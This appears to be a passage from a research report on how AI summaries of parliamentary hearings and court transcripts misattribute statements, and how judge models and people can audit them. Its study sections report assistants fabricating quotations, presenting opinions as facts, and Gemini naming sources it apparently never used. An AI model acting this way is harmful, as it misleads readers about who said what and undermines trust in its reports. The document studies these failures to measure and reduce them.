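A more direct method is to split the summary into attributed claims and check each against the named speaker's own words. In *PublicHearingBR*, Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for this and tried it on 206 public hearings of the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies.

1. Collect everything that each person said at the hearing.
2. Cut each person's words into passages of five sentences, with an overlap of one sentence.
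3. Store the embeddings of these passages in a separate database for each person.
4. For each opinion in the summary, search only the database of the person it names, and retrieve the four most similar passages.
5. Give the opinion and the four passages to a judge model, which is a language model that assesses another model's output, and ask whether the opinion follows from them.

The restriction in step 4 makes this a test of attribution. Suppose a summary falsely claims that Dr Orsak testified that limiters had cut deaths by half. A search of the whole transcript would find Ms Bram saying almost exactly that, and a careless judge would pass the claim. A search of only Dr Orsak's words would find "Crashes fell in the trial, but I would not put a number on it yet", which doesn't support the claim.

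Embeddings do no harm at this stage. They tend to place a statement close to its opposite, which is even useful, because if a summary reverses a witness's position, the judge most needs to see the passage where the witness said the contrary.

The procedure needs changes for adversarial hearings. If Dr Orsak had answered "yes, by half", a judge could not tell from her words alone what she had agreed to. Fernandes and colleagues observe that some opinions emerge only from a participant's agreement or disagreement with others. The judge should therefore also see the preceding question, labelled as context that can't support the claim by itself. Four passages may also miss a qualification that the witness added an hour later. Current models can read far more than twenty sentences at once, so for all but the longest testimony it is safer to give the judge everything the person said.

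The judge also needs instructions on nested speech, such as the drivers' complaint that Dr Orsak passed on. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist for judging summaries of conversations. One item has the judge check that the summary presents jokes, hypotheticals and remarks reported from others as such, not as the speaker's own position. The developers also tightened another item so that a summary could no longer present one side of a mixed view as the whole view. That would help ensure a fair summary of Dr Orsak, who wanted limiters on some buses but not on others.

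Direct quotations can be checked without a judge, by searching the record for the exact text. Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026) did this in *Who Speaks Matters* for AI summaries of Italian parliamentary debates. They found exact matches for 95% of the quotations from Google's NotebookLM. Their own system scored 100%, which was guaranteed because it copies quotations from the record by position. A string search takes little computation and is repeatable, but it will reject a quotation over a changed comma. The search must also be limited to the named speaker's words, or a genuine quotation attributed to the wrong person will pass.

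### Calculating precision and recall

Once the judge or a person has ruled on every claim, attribution precision and recall are simple fractions.

> precision = supported claims / attributed claims
>
> recall = correctly credited main positions / main positions in the record

Suppose a summary contains 10 attributed claims, 8 of them correct, and the record contains 16 main positions. If each correct claim covers a different main position, precision is 8/10 = 0.8 and recall is 8/16 = 0.5. If two of the correct claims repeat the same position, precision stays at 0.8 but recall drops to 7/16, or about 0.44.

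The same counts can be set out by speaker.

| Speaker | Claims in the summary | Correct claims | Main positions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor of the bill | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Opponent | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| First witness | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Second witness | 0 | 0 | 2 | none | 0.00 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The totals don't show that the sponsor scored very well and that the summary left out one witness. But with so few claims, a single error changes the opponent's precision by a third. Even the total is uncertain, because if the ten claims were a random sample of a system's output, 8 correct out of 10 would be compatible with a true precision from about 0.5 to 0.94. Comparing speakers or parties fairly therefore requires many summaries.

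The result also depends on what counts as one claim. "Dr Orsak supports limiters on long-distance buses but opposes them on city buses" should count as two, because a summary could get one half right and the other wrong. But claims can also be split too finely. Fernandes and colleagues built their reference lists by having GPT-4o extract participants' opinions from news articles by the Chamber's own news agency. The model often counted a claim and the quotation illustrating it as separate opinions. Merging these by hand cut the total from 3,054 to 2,203. An auditor should write down the splitting rule before counting and apply it to every speaker.

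The Brazilian study's use of "precision" can mislead, because it means the share of a summary's opinions that also appear in the news article. A true and correctly credited opinion lowers that figure if the journalist had no room for it. The study's five-step check for unsupported opinions, described above, is what corresponds to attribution precision.

### How far to trust a judge model

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on separate types of error. Human annotators marked the errors in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and four models then tried to find them. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two strongest models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries that the judge catches and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing would score 50%.

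| Error type in *DIAL-SUMMER* | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution (speakers swapped or wrongly named) | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Viewpoint distortion (a speaker's statement given as fact) | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Missed turn (part of the conversation left out) | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Changed meaning (altered wording that changes the sense) | 55.0% | 51.6% |

A judge with a balanced accuracy of about 70% at detecting wrong speakers is useful for screening summaries but not for certifying them. The two models differ by more than 20 points on "viewpoint distortion", which is close to what a hearing's auditor would call attribution loss. A judge that is good at detecting one type of error may be poor at detecting another, so one overall accuracy figure is not enough.

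The results for changed meaning are the most worrying, because that category includes questions rewritten as statements and would also include many stance reversals. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept more rewording than their fairly strict annotators did, which may explain part of the gap. The conversations also had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who are much harder to confuse than six members of a committee.

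Both models date from 2025, and stronger judges have since appeared. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared several of them with human labels of faithfulness. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the annotators, but the researchers found it too expensive to run on all their data and chose Kimi K3 instead. The labels covered faithfulness in general, not faithfulness to individual speakers.

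Models that improve overall may not improve as much at telling speakers apart. *MSU-Bench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about recordings with several speakers. Weaker models often chose "unknown", while stronger ones tended to pick the wrong person. In one part of the test, 67% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from picking the wrong speaker. Judging a written summary is a different task, but the result is a reason to measure speaker errors separately even when a judge's overall accuracy is high.

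The judge's verdicts also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. A consultant at the Brazilian Chamber checked 4,238 opinions from ChatGPT's summaries against the four retrieved passages, and Fernandes and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the consultant's. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o caught 67% of the unsupported opinions and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones. With a prompt that required supporting sentences and told the model to reject an opinion when in doubt, it caught 91% but wrongly flagged 22%.

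For finding errors, the strict prompt is better if someone has time to review the flags, nearly two-thirds of which were false alarms. For estimating precision, it is badly misleading. It flagged 30% of all the opinions, whereas the consultant had rejected only 12%, so a naive auditor would report a precision of 0.70 instead of 0.88. A standard correction removes most of this distortion if the auditor knows the judge's error rates from a hand-labelled sample:

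> true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the strict prompt's figures, this gives (0.30 − 0.22) / (0.91 − 0.22), or about 0.12, which matches the consultant's figure because the rates come from the same data. On new hearings, the correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at similar rates. The usual danger is that a judge is too lenient. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites several studies in which language models were over-confident in calling text faithful.

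### Where people are still needed

All these tests are scored against human labels, but people also make mistakes when they judge a whole summary at once. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four widely used sets of summaries, mostly of news, that annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But the annotators' labels mostly behaved more like an average, so a summary with one unsupported sentence among several supported ones could still be labelled faithful.

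In one of the four sets, all five judge models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. In the others, the share was between 2% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues reviewed a sample of 78 flagged sentences by hand and found that 61 were unfaithful. Their judges were small open models that disagreed with a careful annotator on roughly 10% to 29% of sentences, so neither the models nor the original human labels were reliable alone. Annotators should judge each claim separately, with the speaker's words in front of them.

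Measuring recall requires people from the start, because someone has to list the main positions. Two annotators can do this independently before either has seen the summary, then settle their differences, which may be considerable. In the 2026 study of arguments in the European Parliament, Cunningham and colleagues had coders with expertise in EU politics decide whether one argument supported another, attacked it or did neither. The coders agreed 76.6% of the time. If annotators can't agree that something was a main position, the auditor can calculate recall with and without it.

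People also need to test the judge before anyone relies on it. The comparison that included Claude Opus 5 is a good example. Its researchers labelled 540 items for tuning the judge's instructions and kept another 108 aside for a further check. While labelling, they could not see which model had written an item or how the first judge had scored it. For a hearing, a random sample may contain too few speaker errors to test the judge. An auditor can add some by swapping names or reversing positions in correct claims, and can include accurate paraphrases to see whether the judge wrongly rejects them.

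Even if the judge does well on this test, a person should check every claim about where a speaker stands on the matter being decided, including claims the judge has passed. Errors in these claims are the most serious, and the judges in *DIAL-SUMMER* did little better than chance on changed meaning. The check is quick if the person already has the relevant passages from step 4.

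## How often models get the speaker or the statement wrong

Published error rates range from a few per cent to almost half, largely because the studies counted different things. The figures closest to real proceedings come from the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies.

### Public hearings in Brazil

Fernandes and colleagues released PublicHearingBR in 2024, with 206 hearings held between November 2021 and May 2024. The average transcript has about 18,000 words and the longest nearly 150,000. The average article by the Chamber's news agency has 627 words and reports about ten opinions from five people.

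The researchers gave each transcript to ChatGPT and asked it to list the people involved and every relevant opinion each had defended. They used an off-the-shelf product because an ordinary user would probably do the same. ChatGPT returned 4,238 opinions, or about 21 per hearing. On average, it found 44.9% of the opinions in the news article (recall), and 24.8% of the opinions it returned were in the article (the study's version of precision). Recall was less than 29% in a quarter of the hearings and at least 60% in another quarter.

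The precision figure looks worse than it is, because a list as long as ChatGPT's could have reached only about 52% even if it had included all 2,203 opinions in the articles. The recall figure depends on one journalist's selection, and the study didn't measure how much a second journalist would have agreed. Still, someone who relied on ChatGPT's list would have missed more than half of what the news agency thought worth reporting.

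The number of opinions that lacked support in the named person's own words is a better guide to faithfulness. The Chamber's consultant rejected 504 of the 4,238 opinions (11.9%), or between two and three per hearing. Fernandes and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the consultant saw only four passages per opinion and the support may have been elsewhere. They report that ChatGPT credited some of the rejected opinions to the wrong participant and got the content of others wrong. They did not count the two types of error separately, so the study shows only that misattribution happened and probably affected fewer than 12% of the opinions.

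ChatGPT's task here was easier than many summarisation tasks. The prompt required every opinion to appear under a person's name, which left little room for attribution loss. The official transcripts also identify the speaker at the start of each turn, so there were no diarization errors to pass on. A prose summary of an automatic transcript can both lose attributions and repeat diarization errors.

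In the same study, the researchers corrected the reference lists that GPT-4o had extracted from the news articles. The two main types of error were split opinions and statements attributed to the wrong participant. The researchers don't say how many statements were misattributed, but a model can evidently confuse speakers even in short articles where a professional writer has made clear who said what and there are usually only about five people to choose from.

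These results are a baseline for 2024, and current models are probably better. The 2026 study of Italian parliamentary debates by Tritella and colleagues is more recent, but its search for exact quotations doesn't cover paraphrases, which give a model more room for error. Anyone could repeat the Brazilian test with a current model, since the transcripts and reference lists are public, but a person would have to check the new opinions against the transcripts because the consultant's verdicts apply only to ChatGPT's old ones.

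### Court filings and news about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, NotebookLM and ChatGPT with GPT-5 on the kind of document search a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States (145 legal documents, 150 news articles and 5 academic papers). They gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents and asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to the details of particular court cases. They tested Gemini and NotebookLM in July 2025 and ChatGPT in August.

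Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. Many were what Hagar and colleagues call "attribution drift", in which someone's opinion is presented as fact. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested claim about the dangers of TikTok. Other answers lost the attribution by using phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. Several of the hallucinations also contained fabricated quotations, which are more serious.

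The paper is inconsistent about how many answers each tool gave. According to the methods section, ChatGPT gave 10 answers because it accepted no more than 100 documents, while Gemini and NotebookLM gave 15 each. The results section instead lists 6 faulty answers out of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 10 for Gemini. Both fractions equal 40%, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the headline rates.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the methods section is right. The five most severe hallucinations made up 14% of the total, so there must have been about 36. The faulty answers contained an average of 4 hallucinations each for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The two versions therefore give different totals:

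> Six faulty answers from Gemini and four from ChatGPT: (6 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1.5) = 36
>
> Four faulty answers from Gemini and six from ChatGPT: (4 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (6 × 1.5) = 31

Only the first total fits. It also means six of Gemini's answers contained two-thirds of all the hallucinations, so the description of typical errors may be based heavily on one tool's errors.

The sample is too small for a reliable rate. Even if the answers were a random sample, 12 faulty ones out of 40 would be consistent with a true rate of about 18% to 45%. NotebookLM's 2 out of 15 would be consistent with 4% to 38%, and Gemini's 6 out of 15 with 20% to 64%. Those ranges overlap, so NotebookLM's lower rate could be partly luck. One author did all the annotation, and whether a document supports a characterisation is often a matter of judgement. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional. The study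 is still good evidence that tools from 2025 turned opinions into facts when summarising legal and political material.

### Quotations and opinions in news answers

The news study by the BBC and the EBU, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is far larger. The 22 participating broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

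In the most quoted result, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the biggest cause, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Some answers had no links, and others cited pages that did not contain the claim. The 45% figure can't be applied to hearings, because a model that summarises a transcript doesn't have to search the web for its source. The ratings for quotations and for separating opinion from fact are more relevant, and the report's appendix has enough data to break them down.

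| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues with quotations | Some issues with quotations | Significant issues with opinion and fact | Some issues with opinion and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 8% | 19% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 6% | 15% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 6% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 6% | 18% |
| All | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 6% | 17% |

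The percentages for quotations are shares of the answers that contained any, and the percentages for distinguishing opinion from fact are shares of all answers. Including lesser issues, about 40% of the answers with quotations had a problem in the quotations, and about 24% of all answers were at least somewhat unclear about what was opinion. The journalists rated whole answers, so the table doesn't show what share of individual quotations was wrong. They also used a single rating for a quotation's words and its speaker, so a fabricated quotation counts the same as a genuine one attributed to the wrong person.

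One of the altered quotations came from the European Parliament, which a ZDF article correctly quoted as saying that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote, in quotation marks but without naming a speaker, that the criteria "remain unmet". This changed a statement of principle into a finding against Türkiye.

Models also attributed claims to broadcasters that had not made them. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" argued that Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions, although SVT, the Swedish broadcaster, had never criticised him. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not. With the same mistake, a model summarising a hearing would write that a witness had denied something the witness never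 addressed.

Gemini often named a source without showing that it had used it. In 54% of its answers, it credited information to a broadcaster or other outlet but either gave no link or linked to somewhere else. None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects the prompt was partly responsible. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini may have responded by mentioning NPR instead of reading its articles. If so, telling a model to attribute every statement could make it name more sources without making its attributions more accurate.

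Models did worse on disputed subjects than on simple facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had significant issues, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. That is a bad sign for summaries of hearings, which are mostly about disputed subjects. But the worst results were for fast-moving stories, such as the trade war (48%) and the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar (47%). Summaries of finished transcripts may avoid that problem, because the transcripts don't change from day to day.

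The share of answers rated as presenting opinions as facts to a significant degree also varied between broadcasters, from 1% to 17%. The organisers briefed everyone with the same definitions and examples, but some of this variation probably reflects differences in how strictly the journalists rated. Some is also due to chance, because each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions.

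The models show signs of improvement. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in its own ratings the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Problems with opinion and fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The first also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which should have given it an advantage, but the second had fewer questions about stories that were still developing.

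The figures are now old. ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October 2025. In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 2025 results in reporting on the EBU's demands for accountability from AI companies.

### Finding the source of a statement

A summariser has to notice that a statement belongs to somebody and name the right person. The studies so far mix these two abilities, but Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) scored them separately in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*. Trained students at Santa Clara University marked 645 sourced statements in 43 American news articles and recorded the source of each. Thirteen models, all available by December 2025, then tried to do the same.

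The models found 62% to 84% of the statements and named the correct source for 80% to 90%. The second range presumably covers only the statements a model found, since a missed statement has no named source to score. If so, multiplying a model's two scores gives a rough estimate of the share of statements it both found and attributed correctly.

| Model | Found the statement | Named the source | Both, estimated |
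|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 83% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 85% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 88% | 54% |

By this estimate, none of the thirteen models scored above about 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most statements but named sources less accurately than the others, perhaps because the statements only it found had the least obvious sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the other extreme, may have found mainly the easy ones.

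The models handled quotation marks and phrases like "according to" well but had more trouble with indirect speech and unnamed groups. In an article about voting rights, three models overlooked a sentence in which several people said that their arrests had confused them. In the same article, a university regent stressed that she was speaking as an individual and not for the university. Two of the three models missed this, and the third picked out a different statement about her. In the invented hearing, Mr Teale similarly said that he spoke only for himself, and a summary that omits this can easily attribute his view to the whole Plains Party.

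CJR's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* reports a better result. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, had seven models extract direct and paraphrased quotes from 20 articles about the war in Afghanistan. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had F1 scores of 94%. The prompt included worked examples, which the researchers found particularly effective. But they had refined an earlier version of the prompt on 20 articles from the same collection, apparently the same ones, so the models might do worse on new articles. The score also reflects whether a model found the quotes, and there is no separate figure for whether it named the right speaker.

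Neither test involved summarising. Vincent and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores. A hearing transcript, unlike an article, labels the speaker of every turn, so direct testimony should be easier to attribute. The difficulties with indirect speech are more relevant within a turn, when a witness reports what a union, a colleague or "some people" said.

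### The hearing that did not take place

An AI system can also get a proceeding wrong when it has no transcript to work from. Marci Harris, a former congressional staffer who blogs as marcidale, describes such a case in *When Congress Hallucinates*. In July 2026, Google's AI-generated answer described, in the past tense, a House subcommittee hearing on public access to legislative data. It named the witnesses and linked to a video. But the House had cancelled votes the day before, members had left town, and the committee had postponed the hearing. When Harris asked another AI tool with web access, it also answered that the hearing had happened.

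Harris argues that neither system invented the event. The committee's own website still listed the hearing under its original date. C-SPAN, which broadcasts Congress, had automatically published a page headed "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies" the day before. The correction was a notice in the House's document repository, which few people would have known how to find. Harris first wrote that software could not reach the file, but later accepted that it had a web address and that the official data feed for Congress carried the update. The feed requires registration.

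She is right that better models alone would not solve this. But the answer was faithful to only some of the official pages, and the repository's notice contradicted it. A listing made in advance is also weak evidence that someone testified. A cautious system would have looked for a transcript or a working video and, finding neither, written that the witnesses were due to appear. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show that a link to an official page does not guarantee accuracy.

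A larger study suggests that such errors are common when chatbots have to find their own sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports on 12,600 answers that six chatbots gave in February 2026 to multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. The chatbots got 1,497 wrong, about 12%. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it relied on a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

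That is encouraging for summaries of hearings, because the user supplies the transcript. But choosing among four or five answers is easier than writing a summary, and accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the researchers asked for free responses instead.

The same researchers tested what happens when the question itself contains a mistake, such as a wrong attribution or a made-up detail. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on sound questions. With the altered questions, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered correctly only 55% of the time. The study has no separate result for wrong attributions, but a legislature could face the same problem. An aide who asks for a summary of "Dr Orsak's evidence that limiters halve deaths" may well receive a summary of evidence that Dr Orsak never gave.

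### Why models make these errors

Researchers have tested several possible causes by experiment, though mostly on much simpler tasks than summarising a hearing.

One possible cause is that models use long inputs unevenly. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different positions. The models generally did best when it was near the beginning or the end and worse when it was in the middle. Since only the position changed, this is strong evidence that position affected performance, at least for models of that time. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that summaries of European Parliament debates tended to leave out speeches from the middle.

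Uneven attention to a long transcript explains omissions better than misattributions. A model will probably not mention a speech it overlooks, but it has evidently used any speech it credits to the wrong person. Length also cannot explain why GPT-4o confused speakers in news articles of about 600 words. In the TikTok study, ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on the most specific question even with only ten documents.

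A more direct explanation for misattribution involves entity binding, the way a model keeps track of which facts belong to which name. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using very short texts, such as one about two people who live in different countries. They found that the model's internal activations contain something like a matching tag for each person and their country. When the researchers swapped the tags, the model's answers changed as if the two people had swapped countries.

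That is experimental evidence for how models connect names with facts, but not for why they get speakers wrong in a hearing. The tags may plausibly become harder to keep apart when ten people discuss the same clause in similar words. This would fit the observation that the wrong name usually belongs to someone else in the source, as when ChatGPT credited Svyrydenko's remark to Zelensky. To test this, researchers would have to look for the tags while a model summarises a real transcript and check whether they are faulty where the summary is wrong.

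Attribution loss may instead occur because models don't separate what people believe from what is true. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for this in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). When a user expressed a false belief in the first person and then asked about that belief, even the newer models answered correctly only 62.6% of the time. They often erred by correcting the belief instead of acknowledging it. But when a third person held the false belief, the newer models were right 95% of the time. Summaries of hearings are almost entirely about what third persons believe, so the experiment supports this explanation less than the paper's title suggests.

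Models may drop attributions because they are compressing the text. "The senator said" takes up space, and the sentence still reads well without it. Hagar and colleagues similarly suggest that models merge their sources into one authoritative voice without conveying who made each claim. They observed the pattern but did not test what causes it. A study could test whether compression is the cause by asking for summaries of the same hearing at several lengths and checking whether attribution loss increases as they get shorter.

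Models also tend to answer even when they lack the information to do so. The assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU report cites work by OpenAI researchers, who argue that training and testing reward models for guessing over expressing uncertainty. If models also guess when summarizing, they will name the most likely speaker when the transcript leaves the speaker unclear. This would be easy to check by removing the speaker's name from a few turns and counting how often the summary supplies one anyway.

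## Trials, depositions and court hearings

When a summary of a parliamentary debate names the wrong speaker, it attributes an opinion to someone who didn't express it. In a summary of a court proceeding, the same error can also make a statement that isn't evidence look like evidence.

### Testimony as question and answer

In common-law courts, such as those of the United States, England and most of Canada, witnesses normally speak only in reply to lawyers' questions. The side that called the witness asks first, and the other side then cross-examines. Cross-examiners can ask leading questions, which contain the answer they want, so the lawyer often supplies nearly all the words. The lawyer's words become evidence only as far as the witness accepts them.

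A witness's reply may mean nothing without the lawyer's words before it. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a study of cross-examinations from real criminal trials, includes an exchange in which the examiner told a suspect he could ask for any unclear question to be rephrased. The transcript records his reply only as "(NOD HEAD)". The examiner then asked whether he was taking any medication, and he said, "Yes, sir." The study's annotators saw up to ten earlier exchanges alongside each answer, and a summariser needs at least as much context.

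Judges usually don't attend depositions. In the United States, a lawyer who objects to a question at a deposition normally states the objection for the record, and the witness answers anyway. A judge may exclude the answer from trial months later. A summary written before any ruling should mention the objection so that readers know the answer could be excluded.

### An invented cross-examination

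In this invented case, Anna Lisle is suing a bus company because one of its buses hit her at a crossing. She says the bus had worn brakes. Her lawyer, Ms Carrow, is cross-examining the company's mechanic, Mr Pell, in front of a jury.

> Ms Carrow asks, "You knew the brakes were worn when you signed that bus out on Monday, didn't you?" Mr Pell replies, "I signed it out, yes." She asks whether anyone had complained. He says, "One of our drivers told me a passenger had smelled burning. I tested the brakes that night and they passed." Ms Carrow says, "So the company skips repairs to save money." Mr Pell replies, "Well, money's always tight." The company's lawyer objects. The judge strikes the last question and answer and tells the jury to disregard both.

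A bad summary might read:

> Mr Pell admitted that he knew the brakes were worn when he signed the bus out. They had given off a burning smell. He said the company skipped repairs because money was tight.

A faithful one would be:

> Mr Pell confirmed that he signed the bus out on Monday. Ms Carrow suggested that he knew the brakes were worn, but he did not say whether he knew. He said a driver had told him that a passenger smelled burning. He also said that he tested the brakes that night and they passed. The judge struck one further exchange.

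The supposed admission is Ms Carrow's premise. Mr Pell's "yes" covers only the signing.

The sentence about the burning smell omits both the passenger and the driver, and the omission has legal consequences. Under the rule against hearsay, a party generally can't use a statement made outside court to prove that it is true, although there are many exceptions. Ms Lisle could probably use the passenger's complaint to show that Mr Pell had received a warning, but might not be able to use it to prove that anything was burning. A lawyer who reads only the bad summary can't tell that the evidence may be hearsay.

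The remark about money should not count as testimony. Court reporters normally leave struck testimony in the transcript, followed by the judge's ruling, so that an appeal court can review it. A model therefore has to disregard an answer because of a ruling that comes later, sometimes by several pages. A summary should include struck testimony, clearly labeled, for a lawyer preparing an appeal, but omit it for someone who has to decide the facts.

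The false admission could affect the outcome. In many US states, a plaintiff can win punitive damages on top of compensation only by proving something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. An admission that the mechanic knew about the brakes would be strong evidence of that. If the company's insurer read the bad summary, it might offer a much larger settlement than the testimony justified. If Ms Carrow relied on it overnight, she might not press Mr Pell for a straight answer the next morning, and might then tell the jury about an admission that the other side could disprove by reading out the transcript. The summary "Mr Pell denied knowing that the brakes were worn" would be just as wrong, but in the company's favour.

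### Allegations, arguments and findings

The claim that the brakes were worn could appear at several stages of a lawsuit like Ms Lisle's, with a different standing each time.

| Where the claim appears | Faithful wording | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The document that opens the lawsuit | "Ms Lisle alleges that the brakes were worn" | An allegation that she still has to prove |
| A ruling on the company's request to dismiss the case | "The judge assumed, for this ruling, that the brakes were worn" | An assumption that decides nothing about the brakes |
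| An engineer's testimony | "The engineer testified that the brakes were worn" | Evidence, which the jury may reject |
| Ms Carrow's closing speech | "Ms Carrow argued that the brakes were worn" | Argument about the evidence |
| The judgment, if a judge decides the case without a jury | "The judge found that the brakes were worn" | A finding, which stands unless an appeal court overturns it |

Statements in rulings on requests to dismiss are especially easy to misattribute. A US judge deciding whether a lawsuit can go ahead normally takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true to see whether they would add up to a valid claim. The ruling may then describe unproven events in the judge's own voice. Judgments also set out each side's case before deciding between them, and an appeal decision may include a dissent. Introducing a statement with "the court said" can therefore mislead readers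 even when a judge wrote it.

### Plaintiff and defendant, prosecution and defence

In court, party skew means unequal errors between plaintiff and defendant, or between prosecution and defence. It need not be political, and the order of a trial could produce it even if the model was not biased toward either side.

When a summary mistakes the premise of a question for testimony, the error usually helps the side that is cross-examining. Such errors would therefore tend to help the defendant when prosecution witnesses testify, and the prosecution when defence witnesses do. An auditor who pooled the summaries from the whole trial might see no difference between the sides, even though each day's summary heavily favoured one of them.

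Omissions are more likely to hurt the defence than the prosecution. A criminal defendant doesn't have to prove anything or testify, and may call no witnesses. The defence case may then consist entirely of the lawyers' arguments and the weaknesses that prosecution witnesses concede under cross-examination. A summary that gave each witness's main account but skipped the concessions could have perfect attribution precision and still leave out the defence. The list of main positions used to measure recall should therefore include those concessions.

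### Tests on legal transcripts

No published test of AI on legal transcripts appears to measure attribution separately. The best-known comparison with human lawyers is the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested four legal tools on seven tasks, including transcript analysis. That task used scanned court transcripts with messy formatting, according to Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025).

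Law firms supplied the questions, documents and reference answers. An outsourcing company recruited "average" lawyers, who believed the work came from an ordinary client. They had two weeks to answer and received the same instructions as the AI tools. An AI model then compared each answer with the reference answer, one required element at a time. Vals AI calls these elements checks, and the score for transcript analysis is the share of checks passed.

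| Respondent | Score | Standard error | Checks passed, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 53.7% | 6.8 | 29 of 54 |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 64.8% | 6.5 | 35 of 54 |
| Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | 77.8% | 5.7 | 42 of 54 |

The number of checks in the table is inferred from the scores and the margins printed beside them. Vals AI doesn't explain the margins, but all three scores and margins fit a test with 54 checks and a margin of one standard error. With so few checks, Vincent AI's lead over the lawyers could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for Harvey's lead, but checks on the same question probably tend to pass or fail together, which makes every score less certain.

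Only these two vendors entered the transcript task, and Vals AI let vendors withdraw from any task before publication. It also disclosed that at least one participant was a customer. The products tested are nearly two years old, so current ones are probably better.

The scoring resembles recall more than precision. An answer that included every required element but attributed Ms Carrow's accusation to Mr Pell could have passed every check, unless one of them covered that point. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark* (2025) reports that Vincent AI lost marks for refusing to answer when it lacked the data, even though Vals AI praised it for doing so. So the results are decent evidence that such tools can find things in a transcript, but weak evidence that they attribute them to the right person. The lawyers' score is also a reason not to treat a hurried human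 summary as the gold standard.

Work on depositions is at an earlier stage. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps a lawyer check an AI summary against the transcript. A model extracts the key facts from the deposition, each with page and line numbers. The software then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, and assesses whether the summary's citations support its sentences. In one example, a summary refers to a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The deposition supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient.

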